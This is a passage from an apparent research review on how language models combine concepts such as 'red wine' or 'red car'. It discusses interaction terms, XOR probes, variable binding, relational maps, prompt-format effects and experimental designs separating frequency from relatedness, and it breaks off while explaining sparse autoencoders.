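However, only exposure to the pair itself, not to its parts, counts as familiarity with the pair. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, separated the two kinds of exposure for the months of the year. Word vectors for the months form a circle, with neighbouring months close together. In vectors with a moderate number of dimensions, the circle remained after the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. Many other words are seasonal, so January and February appear near similar words even if they never appear in the same sentence.

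Related concepts can therefore have overlapping vectors without appearing as a pair. Researchers could use the same deletion to distinguish between the two explanations for "red wine". They could train one language model on the full text and another on the text without any sentence that contains both words, then measure the interaction in each model with balanced prompts. The interaction depends on training on the pair if it disappears in the second model, but if it remains, it comes from what the model learned about red things and wine separately.

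Some arrangements of vectors don't come from co-occurrence. In another experiment in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a small network learned to give the direction from one American city to another, a task that requires the cities' positions. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities co-occurred more often than any others. The network still arranged its city vectors like a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98.

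## The view that models compute interactions for any pair when the task needs them

The explanations so far attribute a departure from the sum to how often the pair occurs or how close its parts are in meaning. Models might instead compute interactions between all sorts of concepts because later layers can use them. "Vermilion carburettor" could then depart from the sum as much as "red wine" does. Some of the evidence comes from pairs that are neither familiar nor related, such as "true" and "banana".

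### Exactly one of two concepts

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two concepts is true when exactly one of them is present. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, credits Marks (2024) with observing that linear probes can often read the XOR of two concepts from a language model, even when the model has no apparent reason to compute it.

This is surprising because an additive code cannot support such a probe. A probe on an additive code can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by detecting "red or car", so its accuracy on balanced data cannot exceed 75 percent.

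The original experiments used Llama 2 13B and statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with negated ones. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". At the final full stop, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. A probe did as well with the words "true" and "banana" at the end of randomly generated text. Probes were less accurate in some other models. An attempt with a different model and Amazon reviews reached at most 75 percent accuracy, and the tiny Pythia 70M exceeded 75 percent only in its last layer.

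### XOR and the interaction term

In the four-way split, h = m + aA + bB + abI, where a and b are +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The product ab is +1 when both or neither are present and −1 when exactly one is. So the interaction term I is multiplied by ab, the quantity that an XOR probe has to read.

If a probe direction w is at right angles to A and B but not to I, its score is w·m + ab(w·I), which depends only on XOR. In the earlier worked example, where the third coordinate is reserved for red cars, one such probe takes half the first coordinate, plus a third of the second, minus twice the third. It scores 0 for neither concept, 1 for red alone, 1 for car alone and 0 for a red car. That network has a marker for red cars and nothing devoted to XOR, so being able to read XOR from a model doesn't show that the model computes XOR in particular.

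An interaction can also exist without a readable XOR. If I = pA + qB for some p and q with |p| + |q| ≤ 1, no threshold can separate the cases, because the line from "neither" to "both" crosses the line from "red" to "car". This includes the earlier example in which the vector for "red car" was a tenth shorter than the sum. A readable XOR is slightly stronger evidence than a nonzero interaction because it rules out a mild rescaling of the parts.

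The probe also has to work when the surrounding text changes. In any context, the sum of its scores for both concepts together and for neither, minus its scores for each concept alone, is 4(w·I). If the probe classifies all four cases correctly in every context, w·I must always have the same sign. The interaction therefore keeps the same sign along at least one direction, w, although the rest of it may change completely.

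### Useful computation or by-product

If XOR directions were as strong as the directions for the concepts themselves, ordinary probes would fail much more often than they do. Suppose a probe for red is trained on texts that never mention cars. In those texts, "red" and "exactly one of red and car" are always true or false together, so the probe would learn an equal mixture of the two directions. When cars appear, the XOR half would reverse and cancel the other half, leaving the probe at chance. Real probes often transfer reasonably well to new kinds of text, which suggests that the XOR directions are weaker. In the Alice experiment, the concepts themselves lay along the first and third main directions of variation, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

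One explanation is that XOR is useful. Two concepts have four possible combinations, so any function of them can be written as a weighted sum of a constant, a, b and ab. A model that computes ab early can build any of these functions later, when another word determines which one is needed. XOR is more specifically useful for negation, since "not" turns a true claim into a false statement and a false claim into a true one. It is harder to think of a use for the XOR of unrelated concepts such as "true" and "banana".

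The other explanation is that XOR is a by-product. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so if it attends to both "Alice" and "not", it copies less about "Alice" when "not" is present. Any such systematic difference is an interaction. Neurons that respond to many concepts could have the same effect, because once one concept has activated a neuron, the neuron responds differently to the next.

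Shuffling the weights of Llama 2 13B somewhat limited the second explanation. "Alice" and "not" remained readable, but accuracy on their XOR did not exceed the 75 percent ceiling. The architecture alone therefore did not make the XOR readable in this case, and training contributed. The XOR may still have been a by-product of the useful computation that a trained network does.

Newgas's small network shows how this could happen. It had 100 inputs, usually with three active at a time, and learned to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. A typical version had 1,000 neurons, too few to have one for each pair. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, so for any two inputs the neurons fall into four groups. The approximate outputs of each group, ignoring the other 98 inputs, are below.

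| Inputs present | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The same neurons also give XOR if we add the middle columns, multiply the sum by 20/3 and subtract 40/3 times the last column. Nobody trained the network to compute XOR, but it became readable because the four groups respond differently enough to reconstruct any function of the two inputs.

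Reading XOR requires larger weights than reading a single input, up to 13.3 compared with 4. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either direction will tend to learn the single concept. This explains how XOR can be readable without disrupting ordinary probes, although Newgas notes that some penalties can reverse this tendency.

The network spread each pair over all its neurons instead of giving each pair its own neuron, even when it had more than 4,950 neurons. Every pair was equally frequent, so familiarity can't explain why some pairs would have an interaction and others wouldn't. When ten or more inputs were active together, however, some networks stopped computing AND and instead output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. Having many active inputs may therefore push a network back towards addition. Each pair had appeared many times, so none was new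 to the network.

### A red car and a blue house

Binding is a much clearer case where a plain sum is not enough. "A red car and a blue house" and "a blue car and a red house" have the same sum, however common red cars are. A model could solve the problem for familiar pairs by storing a direction for each, but to handle a vermilion carburettor next to a turquoise gearbox, it needs a method that works for pairs that were not in its training data.

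Shu measured interactions in a simple binding task. The prompts stated facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and then asked about one of the two people. The four-way split varied Lina's and Niko's colours. With only two possible colours, their interaction depends on whether the colours match, which is again an XOR. For comparison, Shu ran the same analysis on sentences that varied grammatical number.

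| Model | Binding, early layer | Binding, middle layer | Binding, late layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 49% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 82% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 65% | 42% |

These are the interaction's shares of the three effects combined, measured in the output of an attention layer. For grammatical number, the share stayed below 10 percent at every depth. In the middle layers, changing Lina's colour moved the activation one way if Niko was red and largely the opposite way if Niko was blue. The average cosine between these two changes ranged from −0.38 to −0.82, depending on the model. If the activation were simply the sum of a contribution from each person's colour, the cosine would be 1.

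Models have presumably read very little about whether Lina is red, so the interaction is unlikely to come from a stored representation of that pair. Shu tested this by estimating a single interaction direction from one set of names and applying it to other names. That direction accounted for 80 to 89 percent of the interaction's squared length. Between 82 and 94 percent of the interaction was also the same regardless of which person the question was about.

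The results don't support the idea that models compute interactions for every pair. When each person had a colour and a shape, the two colours interacted strongly, but a colour and a shape hardly did, with shares of about 1 percent or less. The interaction between colours also didn't depend on the question, since its share was 42 to 59 percent when the question was about shapes, almost the same as when it was about colours. This interaction may help with some other task, or be a by-product. A mechanism that detects repeated words could also contribute, since the same word occurs twice when the colours match.

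### Interactions that depend on the task

The experiments with months by Arora and colleagues distinguish interactions that a model uses from those that are only present in it. In a typical prompt, a conference lasts from January to March, and the model has to name the month when an equally long period starting in May ends. Llama 3.1 8B had the right month among its top three predictions 85 percent of the time.

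Removing the interaction between the first two months in the middle layers sharply reduced this figure. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, replacing the last token's activation with only its overall mean and one interaction term. Up to about layer 17 of 32, the interaction between the first two months was enough to preserve performance. In later layers, the three-way interaction among all the months was enough, and the model did better with it than with its complete activation. The individual months' separate effects were unnecessary at those points and may have hurt performance.

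The useful interactions generalize across pairs. The one for January and March resembles the one for May and July, because both gaps are two months. Replacing the component for one gap with the component for another shifted the model's prediction towards the corresponding later month. Arora and colleagues also inserted the interaction from prompts about clock hours into prompts about months, which recovered much of the performance lost by removing the original.

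Their control prompts, which contained the same months without the task, only partly support the task-based view. The interactions between two months still had a clear structure, so appearing together in the prompt seems to be enough to produce them. But the three-way interaction was no longer organised by the answer. Models may therefore produce many pairwise interactions automatically and build more specific ones when a task requires them.

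### One rule for every pair

An interaction can follow a rule as simple as addition. Suppose a model adds the vectors for a colour and an object as usual, then also adds their product, multiplied coordinate by coordinate. With made-up vectors, let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), car (2, 1) and house (1, 2). A scene with a red car and a blue house has the same sum, (4, 4), as a scene with a blue car and a red house. The products in the first scene are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which total (2, 2). In the second they are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which total (1, 1). The products therefore distinguish the scenes, and the same rule applies to any new pair of colour and object whose vectors the model has.

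In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that small transformers can learn something like this. They trained the models on scenes with up to two objects, each a combination of attributes such as colour and shape, and tested them on combinations absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed about half of them in training to recognise the rest reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30 percent was usually enough. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training rose from 30 to 40 percent.

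The researchers then tried to predict the models' scene vectors from the attributes alone. A sum predicted which attributes were present, but not which belonged together. Adding products to the sum fixed this, even for unseen objects. Across about 500 trained models, the ones that recognised new objects best also had the vectors that this kind of formula predicted best. This is consistent with Nagar and colleagues' finding that multiplication fails for compound words, because they replaced the sum with the product, whereas here the products are added to the sum.

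CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space, behaved differently. The sum of the concepts explained 84 percent of the variation in its text vectors and 71 percent in its image vectors. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted that sum, probes could no longer identify the separate concepts, but they could still identify the objects with 99 percent accuracy in text and 85 percent in images. CLIP therefore represents something about each combination beyond its parts. Some of this information may require no training, since probes on an image encoder with random weights still reached 66 percent accuracy after the same subtraction.

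No simple rule seems to produce CLIP's interactions. Networks trained to predict its vectors from concept labels usually got the concepts right for objects they had not been trained on, but were much worse at predicting which concepts belonged together. For image vectors, their accuracy on these pairings never exceeded 20 percent, however large the network. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP in effect has to memorise combinations. This is the best evidence in these studies for representations specific to a pair. But the experiments used artificial scenes and didn't compare common combinations with rare ones, so they don't show that CLIP memorises familiar ones in particular.

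A rule based on products can also make a general code look specific to each pair. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied who does what to whom in sentences such as one about a doctor treating a nurse. In three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe at the end of the sentence identified the roles with about 98 percent accuracy. But a probe trained on some pairs of people scored only 28 percent on other pairs, where chance is 50 percent.

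If the model represents a role by multiplying it with the person's vector, the difference between a doctor who acts and a doctor who is acted on is (agent − patient) × doctor. That direction changes with the noun, so a probe trained on teachers and students may not work for drivers and passengers. The failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that the model has memorised each pair. It doesn't prove that the model uses products either. A score so far below chance suggests a quirk of the test, which is also how Dawlah and colleagues interpret it.

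A recent method describes part of an activation as a combination of directions that each correspond to a word in the model's vocabulary. Their main result is that the information is mostly outside this part. Reading only the 16 strongest word directions, the probe scored 57 to 59 percent, no better than with a random set of the same size. It scored 95 to 98 percent on the rest of the activation. Someone who looked only at the word directions would see a doctor, a nurse and a treatment, and could wrongly conclude that the model represents the sentence as a plain list of concepts.

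### How a sum can bind

Binding doesn't always require an interaction in the activations, because a transformer has a separate vector for every token position. In "a red car and a blue house", it can represent red plus car at "car" and blue plus house at "house". Which color goes with which object becomes ambiguous only if the model adds the two sums into a single vector.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer that works this way. Given a list of facts such as "Alice lives in Paris", it answered a question about one of them. According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of the same project, the model had two layers and each prompt contained five to eight facts. At the end of each fact, the first layer wrote an "address" for the person and the relation, such as Alice and "lives in", and separately wrote the answer,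 Paris. The second layer compared the question with every address and copied the answer from the best match.

The address was almost exactly the sum of a shared mean, one vector for the person and one for the relation. This sum explained 99.8 percent of the variation between the 1,000 possible addresses. Its cosine with the actual address averaged 0.9996 and was never lower than 0.992. The model also used these addresses. When the researchers moved the correct address to another fact and corrupted the original, the model confidently gave the other fact's answer.

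A sum is enough here because the second layer needs only an AND. If a matching person and a matching relation each add one point, the right fact scores 2 and the others score 1 or 0. Attention then exaggerates the differences between the scores and selects the highest. The model combines the two concepts nonlinearly when it chooses which position to read, but the stored address remains a sum.

The model also saw each of these combinations of person and relation roughly 100,000 times on average during training on 16 million prompts, yet it had no dedicated direction for any of them. This counts against the idea that frequency alone creates dedicated representations. It fits the earlier argument about when a dedicated direction is worth having, because every combination in the task behaved as its parts implied, so a dedicated direction would not have helped.

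A sum can record order within one vector if its terms have different weights. In *Order by Scale* (2025), another small transformer used the relative sizes of vectors to encode which item came first. For instance, twice duck plus capybara differs from duck plus twice capybara. Similarly, if the model gives everything about the car double weight, swapping the car's colour with another object's changes the total.

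Such a code has no interaction if the researcher's two factors are the car's colour and the house's colour, because each colour contributes the same vector whatever the other is. So the two-scene argument rules out adding one fixed vector per concept in one place, but not every additive code. Both examples come from transformers without MLPs that were trained on artificial tasks, and larger language models may combine several methods.

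### What is left of the familiar-pair view

Novel pairs are not always plain sums, which contradicts the familiar-pair view. The interaction Shu found for Lina's and Niko's colours carried over to other names, and Uselis and colleagues' small models formed interactions for objects that were not in their training data. A large interaction for "red wine" therefore does not, by itself, indicate that the pair is familiar.

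Familiar pairs may still have a stored component as well as a computed one. The interaction for "red wine" could be the sum of a general part, which the model would compute for any colour and drink, and a part it learned from that phrase. None of these experiments varied how often real phrases occurred in a language model's training text, so none could detect the learned part. CLIP's combinations show that interactions can be hard to predict from a general rule, which is compatible with a learned part.

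A general rule for interactions would also make storing pairs less useful. If the model already computes part of the correction for "red wine", a stored direction for that pair adds only the rest. Fewer pairs would then be common enough to justify a stored direction.

Researchers could look for the stored part by adding products to the test proposed earlier, which fits a rule to rare pairs and applies it to common ones. If the part that the rule fails to predict grows with frequency among pairs that are equally regular and equally related, familiarity adds something that the general rule doesn't provide. Checking whether an interaction persists when the task doesn't need it would be less informative, because Shu's colour interactions did so even for names that the models had little reason to store with a colour.

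## Whether related or unrelated pairs are more consistent across contexts

The four views differ on how stable a combination should be when the surrounding text changes. No published experiment appears to have tested the claim that unrelated combinations behave consistently across contexts while related ones do not. Such a difference might seem to show that related pairs have representations of their own. The closest studies concern facts about objects, single words, prompt formats and grammatical number, and some of their results suggest the opposite pattern.

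The claim's meaning also depends on which vector researchers compare. For unrelated pairs, stable pair vectors would fit the additive default, but stable interaction terms would contradict it.

### What each view predicts

| View | Size of the interaction term | Its stability across contexts | Stability of the whole pair vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar pairs get their own representation | Large for frequent pairs, small for rare ones | High for frequent pairs, mostly noise for rare ones | Somewhat higher for frequent pairs |
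| Familiar pairs are sums as well | Small for all regular pairs | Mostly noise | As stable as the parts, whatever the pair |
| Relatedness bends the sum | Large for related pairs, common or rare | High if the noun alone settles the adjective's meaning, low if the context also changes it or if interference varies | Lower for related pairs if the interaction varies with the context |
| Models compute interactions when the task needs them | Large for any pair when the task calls for it | High within a task, lower between tasks | Changes with the task for any pair |

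Only the relatedness view predicts the claimed pattern, that unrelated pairs are more consistent, and only in the versions where the context alters the interaction. The familiar-pair view predicts that frequent pairs are more stable than rare ones. Related pairs tend to be frequent, so it also predicts that they will usually look more stable than unrelated ones. The claim, if true, would count against the familiar-pair view.

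Two rows are less definite than they look. The additive view is compatible with large interactions that have little effect on the model's output, and it doesn't imply anything about how stable they would be. The task-based view doesn't specify how far an interaction extends beyond the task that requires it. Shu's colour interactions, for instance, persisted when the question was about shapes.

### Why a dedicated direction should be stable

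A model with a dedicated direction for "red car" would add the same vector every time the pair appears, which should make the pair's vectors more consistent across contexts.

For example, suppose the vector for "red car" in each context has two components at right angles, each with a squared length of 1. One is the sum of red and car, and it is the same in every context. The other comes from the surrounding text and points in an unrelated direction in each context. The table shows what happens if the model adds a third component for the pair, with a squared length of 0.5 and at right angles to everything else.

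| Further component for "red car" | Cosine between pair vectors in two contexts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 |
| The same in both contexts | 0.60 |
| Present in only one context | 0.45 |
| In a different direction in each context | 0.40 |

A dedicated direction could therefore produce low consistency only if the model used it in some contexts and not others. For example, a model might use a direction for "red wine" in a recipe but not in a description of a stain. The interaction terms from different contexts would then lie along one line and differ only in strength, which researchers could check. If the terms point in many directions instead, the model has no single vector for the pair.

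Context-dependent meaning would make a related pair's interaction vary across contexts even without a stored representation of the pair. A "hot pepper" is spicy in a recipe but may only be at a high temperature when it comes out of an oven. Both readings are available because people associate both kinds of heat with peppers. An unrelated pair such as "hot doorknob" has one likely reading, so its interaction may change less.

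Interference could also make related pairs less consistent across contexts. The surrounding text acts as noise for anything that reads "red" and "wine" from the sum of their vectors, and noise causes more errors when the two vectors overlap. Later layers might therefore misread a related pair differently in each context and write different errors into the activation. This is a conjecture, because Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, not consistency across contexts.

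Low consistency is better evidence if "context" means the other member of the pair. The test is then whether "red" changes the activation in the same way for cars, houses and wine. A direction reserved for red cars would make the change for cars different from the others. Low consistency would show that the two concepts interact, though the model could have computed the interaction by a general rule.

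### Facts such as the colour of bananas

The closest research uses this second kind of context. Researchers can approximate how a model retrieves a fact by fitting a linear map for a relation such as "has the colour". They apply the map to the model's activation for "banana" and check whether the result gives "yellow". If the model combines the relation with each object in the same way, the map should also work for other objects.

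Such maps generalise imperfectly, and *Non-linear relational composition in large language models* (McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya, 2025) identifies two reasons. Combinations that the model retrieves accurately generalise better than those it gets wrong or is unsure about. Generalisation also improves when the entities in different facts are more similar, so a map fitted on bananas should transfer better to lemons than to fire engines. An earlier version of the work, *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear*, reports the same two factors for GPT-J, an open model.

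This similarity is between entities in different facts, such as banana and lemon, while the claim about related pairs concerns similarity within a combination, such as banana and yellow. The study therefore doesn't test whether "yellow banana" is more or less consistent than "yellow piano".

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the combination depends nonlinearly on the meanings of its components, and compare this with human judgements of adjective-noun phrases. Their finding would also follow from any smooth nonlinear rule, because a straight line approximates a curve well only near the point where it was fitted. For example, the line 2x − 1 approximates x² well near x = 1. At 1.1 it gives 1.2 instead of 1.21, but at 2 it gives 3 instead of 4. A model that applied one curved rule to every object and stored nothing about particular combinations would show the same decline with distance.

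Even a perfect linear map would not make these combinations additive. The map is linear in the object's activation for a fixed relation, but each relation has its own matrix. The difference between asking for a banana's colour and its taste therefore depends on the activation for "banana", and this dependence is an interaction between relation and object in the four-way split.

The combinations that a model retrieves most accurately also follow the shared map best. This is some evidence against the claim, because a model is probably better at retrieving facts that it has often read. Accuracy may also matter for a trivial reason, since a map can hardly predict an answer that the model doesn't reliably produce.

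*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes an explanation that would make related pairs more consistent. Early layers add an object's attributes to its vector, and the hypothesis is that a linear map works better the more prominent the attribute already is there, as yellow might be after the model reads "banana". Typical combinations would then be more regular. This may depend on how the question is worded, since the paper also notes earlier findings that the fit of such maps varies with the phrasing of the relation.

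### How context moves single words

More is known about how context changes the vector for a single word than for a pair. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into six short templates. The neutral template was "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word. The other five focused on the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word, they subtracted its vector in the neutral template from its vector in another template and called the difference a displacement.

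If the effects of word and context simply added, every word would have the same displacement. The displacements shared a general direction, but their spread corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees from the average, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. Words and contexts therefore interact even when no second concept is present. An experiment on "red car" has to separate this interaction from the one between "red" and "car", which researchers can do by running the four-way split within each context.

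Part of the variation was related to a word's density and concreteness. Hu and colleagues measured density as a word's average similarity to other words in an older set of word vectors. Context moved denser words less, with rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 across four models and three depths. Concrete words, such as names of objects, moved in more uniform directions than abstract words (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41).

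The density result can be reconciled with the claim that relatedness makes representations less stable, because density measures how close a word is to the vocabulary in general. "Red" and "wine" could both be in dense neighbourhoods without being close to each other. The effect is also modest, since a rank correlation of −0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ranks. Hu and colleagues balanced density against concreteness but don't describe doing the same for word frequency, which may explain some of the effect.

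The researchers also predicted how context would move a word in one model by averaging the displacements of other words in that model. They weighted each of these words by how similarly it moved to the test word in a different model. The predictions matched the actual displacements better than predictions with shuffled weights did, even after the researchers removed the movement common to all words. So the word-specific part of a displacement is at least partly systematic and shared between models. If the same holds for pairs, the changes in a vector for "red wine" from one context to the next could still follow a general rule.

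The relations between concepts may also be more stable than the vectors themselves. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* compared tables of similarities between many concepts under different sets of examples in the prompt. For Llama 3 70B, the tables became more alike as the number of examples rose from 1 to 24, with little further gain after that. The cosine between a pair's vectors in two contexts would not show this kind of stability, because if a context rotated every pair's vector in the same way, that cosine would be low but the similarities between pairs would stay the same.

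### Vectors that change with the prompt format

Changing the format can alter a vector much more than changing the topic. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, including antonym, synonym and singular to plural. They presented each one as open questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, using prompts that contained a few solved examples.

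The researchers built two vectors for each prompt, each by summing the outputs of a few attention heads. For the function vector, they chose the heads whose outputs did the most to restore the right answer when inserted into a prompt with scrambled examples. For the concept vector, a term they use more narrowly than usual, they chose the heads whose outputs were most similar across prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. The two sets of top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models.

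Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Within one type of format, function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The vectors chosen for stability grouped by relation rather than by format, though they kept some trace of the format.

These cosines could arise because the model represents "antonym" differently in each format, or because each function vector is a plain sum of a format component and a relation component. Suppose the format components have length 3, the relation components have length 1, and all of them are at right angles. Two different relations in one format then have a cosine of 9/10, and one relation in two formats has a cosine of 1/10. The relation component is the same in both formats, but the longer format component largely determines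 the cosine. To find out whether relation and format interact, researchers would have to cross two relations with two formats and apply the four-way split.

Opiełka and colleagues also tested how the vectors affect the output of Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms and French translations, followed by "salty". The model gave the French translation a higher probability than "sweet", which got only 2 percent. Adding a function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French questions instead made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions did the same for an opening bracket. The more stable vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

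Stability therefore did not imply causal importance. Function vectors had larger effects than the stable vectors when the formats matched, and the stable vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The model might similarly make little use of a stable "red car" vector, while an unstable one could strongly affect its predictions. Finding out whether the model uses a vector requires intervening on the activation as well as measuring consistency.

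Some relations may have no stable vector. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found stable representations of relations such as antonym but not of "previous" and "next". Vectors can also function similarly despite a low cosine similarity. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering vectors from different prompt variations pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

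### Separating the stable part from the rest

Researchers can try to divide a vector into parts instead of scoring the whole vector as stable or unstable. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns one direction shared by all contexts and, for each context, another direction at right angles to the shared one. A classifier uses both directions to predict whether the concept is present, but it can use the shared direction alone when the context is unknown.

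In one of their tests, a classifier had to tell singular subjects from plural ones. Some subjects were simple, such as "The boy", and others contained an extra clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95 percent of singular subjects were simple and 95 percent of plural subjects had the extra clause. The researchers then reversed these proportions. A classifier that had learned to detect the clause instead of grammatical number would fall from 95 percent accuracy to 5 percent.

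| Model | Ordinary linear probe | Shared direction alone | Shared and context-specific directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 19% | 85% | 86% |
| Gemma 2B, layer 10 | 9% | 69% | 13% |
| Ministral 3B, layer 10 | 7% | 79% | 6% |

These accuracies were measured after the reversal; before it, all were above 90 percent. The ordinary probe had mostly learned the clause, so its failure on the new data is weak evidence about how the models represent number. The models did have a stable direction for number, and a better method recovered much of it. Researchers who saw only the probe's failure could easily have concluded that the representation was unstable.

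In Gemma and Ministral, adding the context-specific direction made the classifier far worse. Almost every training subject with an extra clause was plural, so that direction had probably learned to predict the usual answer for its context. It was more useful for steering, where both directions together often had a stronger effect than the shared direction alone.

Karlekar and colleagues propose testing whether context-specific directions contain anything about the concept by swapping them between contexts and measuring how much accuracy falls. They tried this on artificial concepts added to real GPT-2 activations. Accuracy barely fell when the concept had only a shared direction, but it fell a great deal when the two contexts had conflicting directions.

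The same procedure could measure how "red" depends on its noun. Red would be the concept and each noun a context, so the method would find one direction for red in general and another for what is specific to red cars or red wine. If swapping the directions for wine and tomatoes did more damage than swapping those for cars and pianos, red would depend more on nouns related to it. The method would miss any change in the strength of red along the shared direction, because it makes the noun-specific directions perpendicular to the shared one. Researchers would also have to repeat the procedure in several kinds of text to learn whether the noun-specific part is stable.

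### Related pairs are usually frequent

Frequency could also explain any difference such a study found, because people often write about things that belong together. Suppose a sample has 100 frequent pairs, 80 of them related, and 100 rare pairs, 20 of them related. If being frequent changes a pair's consistency by 0.2 and relatedness has no effect, the average change is 0.16 for related pairs and 0.04 for unrelated ones. The study would still find a difference of 0.12 between the groups.

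Frequency seems to matter for facts. Opiełka and colleagues cite a finding by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that how well linear maps work for relations depends on how often the concepts appear in the training text. This could contribute to the link that McCoy and colleagues found between accurate retrieval and generalisation. It also suggests that exposure can make combinations more regular, whereas under the familiar-pair view, exposure should create exceptions.

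Exposure can change how related two concepts are inside the model. Lu and colleagues trained small command models on 100,000 examples each, varying the share of all possible commands that the examples covered from 4 to 80 percent. The vectors for words with similar functions clustered together when the examples included few distinct commands, and were closer to right angles when they included more. If a study measured relatedness by the angle between a model's vectors and then held it constant, it would also remove part of the effect of exposure. Human ratings of relatedness avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model.

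### Crossing frequency with relatedness

A better design would choose pairs so that frequency and relatedness vary independently. Researchers could use an open model such as Pythia, since they can count phrases in its training text. They would need to check each candidate pair below against phrase counts and relatedness ratings.

| | Related | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | red wine, green grass | red car, white box |
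| Rare | yellow custard, white yoghurt | yellow piano, green violin |

Related pairs that are rare in text are surprisingly easy to find, because writers seldom mention the obvious. For example, custard is typically yellow, so writers rarely mention its colour. Colours are a good choice of adjective. "Big" and "good" also form many frequent phrases, but they would add interactions with the noun that are unrelated to frequency.

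The researchers should measure frequency by counting how often each phrase occurs in the training text, which lets them include phrases with a count of zero. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* calculated PMI from Google Books and discarded phrases that never occurred there. That was reasonable for describing a benchmark, but it would remove the most novel pairs from this experiment.

Frequent but unrelated pairs are the hardest to find. Suppose two words each make up one in a million tokens of a training text with 300 billion tokens. By chance, they would occur next to each other 0.3 times, so a pair that occurs 12,000 times is 40,000 times more common than chance. Writers must have some reason to put the words together that often. If the things go together in the world, the pair is related. Otherwise the phrase is probably a name or an idiom, like "Red Cross", whose meaning isn't the sum of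 its parts anyway.

Pairs of common words avoid this problem. If "red" and "car" each made up one in 5,000 tokens, chance alone would produce 12,000 occurrences of "red car". But the words in the other three groups must then be about equally common, or the experiment won't separate the effect of the pair's frequency from that of its parts. "Vermilion carburettor" is a good example of a novel pair, but its words are too rare for a fair comparison with "red car".

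Each pair should appear in the same varied contexts, such as a story, a product listing, a question about colour and a question about price. In each context, researchers would run the four prompts and calculate the size and direction of the interaction term. They could then jointly estimate the effects of pair frequency, relatedness and the frequency of each word. If pair frequency and relatedness remain correlated at 0.8, the variance of their estimated effects is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, so the study would need nearly three times as many pairs to be as precise as it would be with no correlation.

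The familiar-pair view would gain support if the interaction grew with frequency among equally related pairs and kept the same direction across all the contexts. If its direction depended on the question, the task-based explanation would be more likely. If the interaction were as large for "yellow custard" as for "red wine", but much smaller for "red car", the results would favour relatedness as the explanation.

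Researchers could also create pairs for the difficult group by controlling the training text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models trained on artificial biographies of 100,000 people. For some people, the training text also combined facts in a chain, and for others it never did. The amount of later fine-tuning made little difference to accuracy on two-step questions, so the outcome depended on the pretraining text. In a similar experiment, one model could be trained on thousands of sentences about yellow pianos and another on none. The pair "yellow piano" would then be familiar to the first model without being an idiom or a typical combination.

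When models were trained on the biographies, the added combinations left less room in each batch for text about individual facts, and the models had more trouble retrieving people's names. Text about yellow pianos would therefore have to replace sentences that mention yellow things and pianos separately, so that each word appears equally often in both models' training data.

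## Whether a dictionary entry for a pair shows that the model has one

A more direct way to look for a dedicated representation is to search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for a "red car" latent, but such a latent could come from the autoencoder's training instead of the model. The dictionary contains thousands of directions learned from the model's activations, and some latents are active only on one particular phrase. Training favors latents for frequent combinations even if the model represents those combinations as plain sums.

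### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two steps. The encoder takes an activation from one layer of the language model and computes a strength for each latent, setting most strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results:

reconstruction = bias + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

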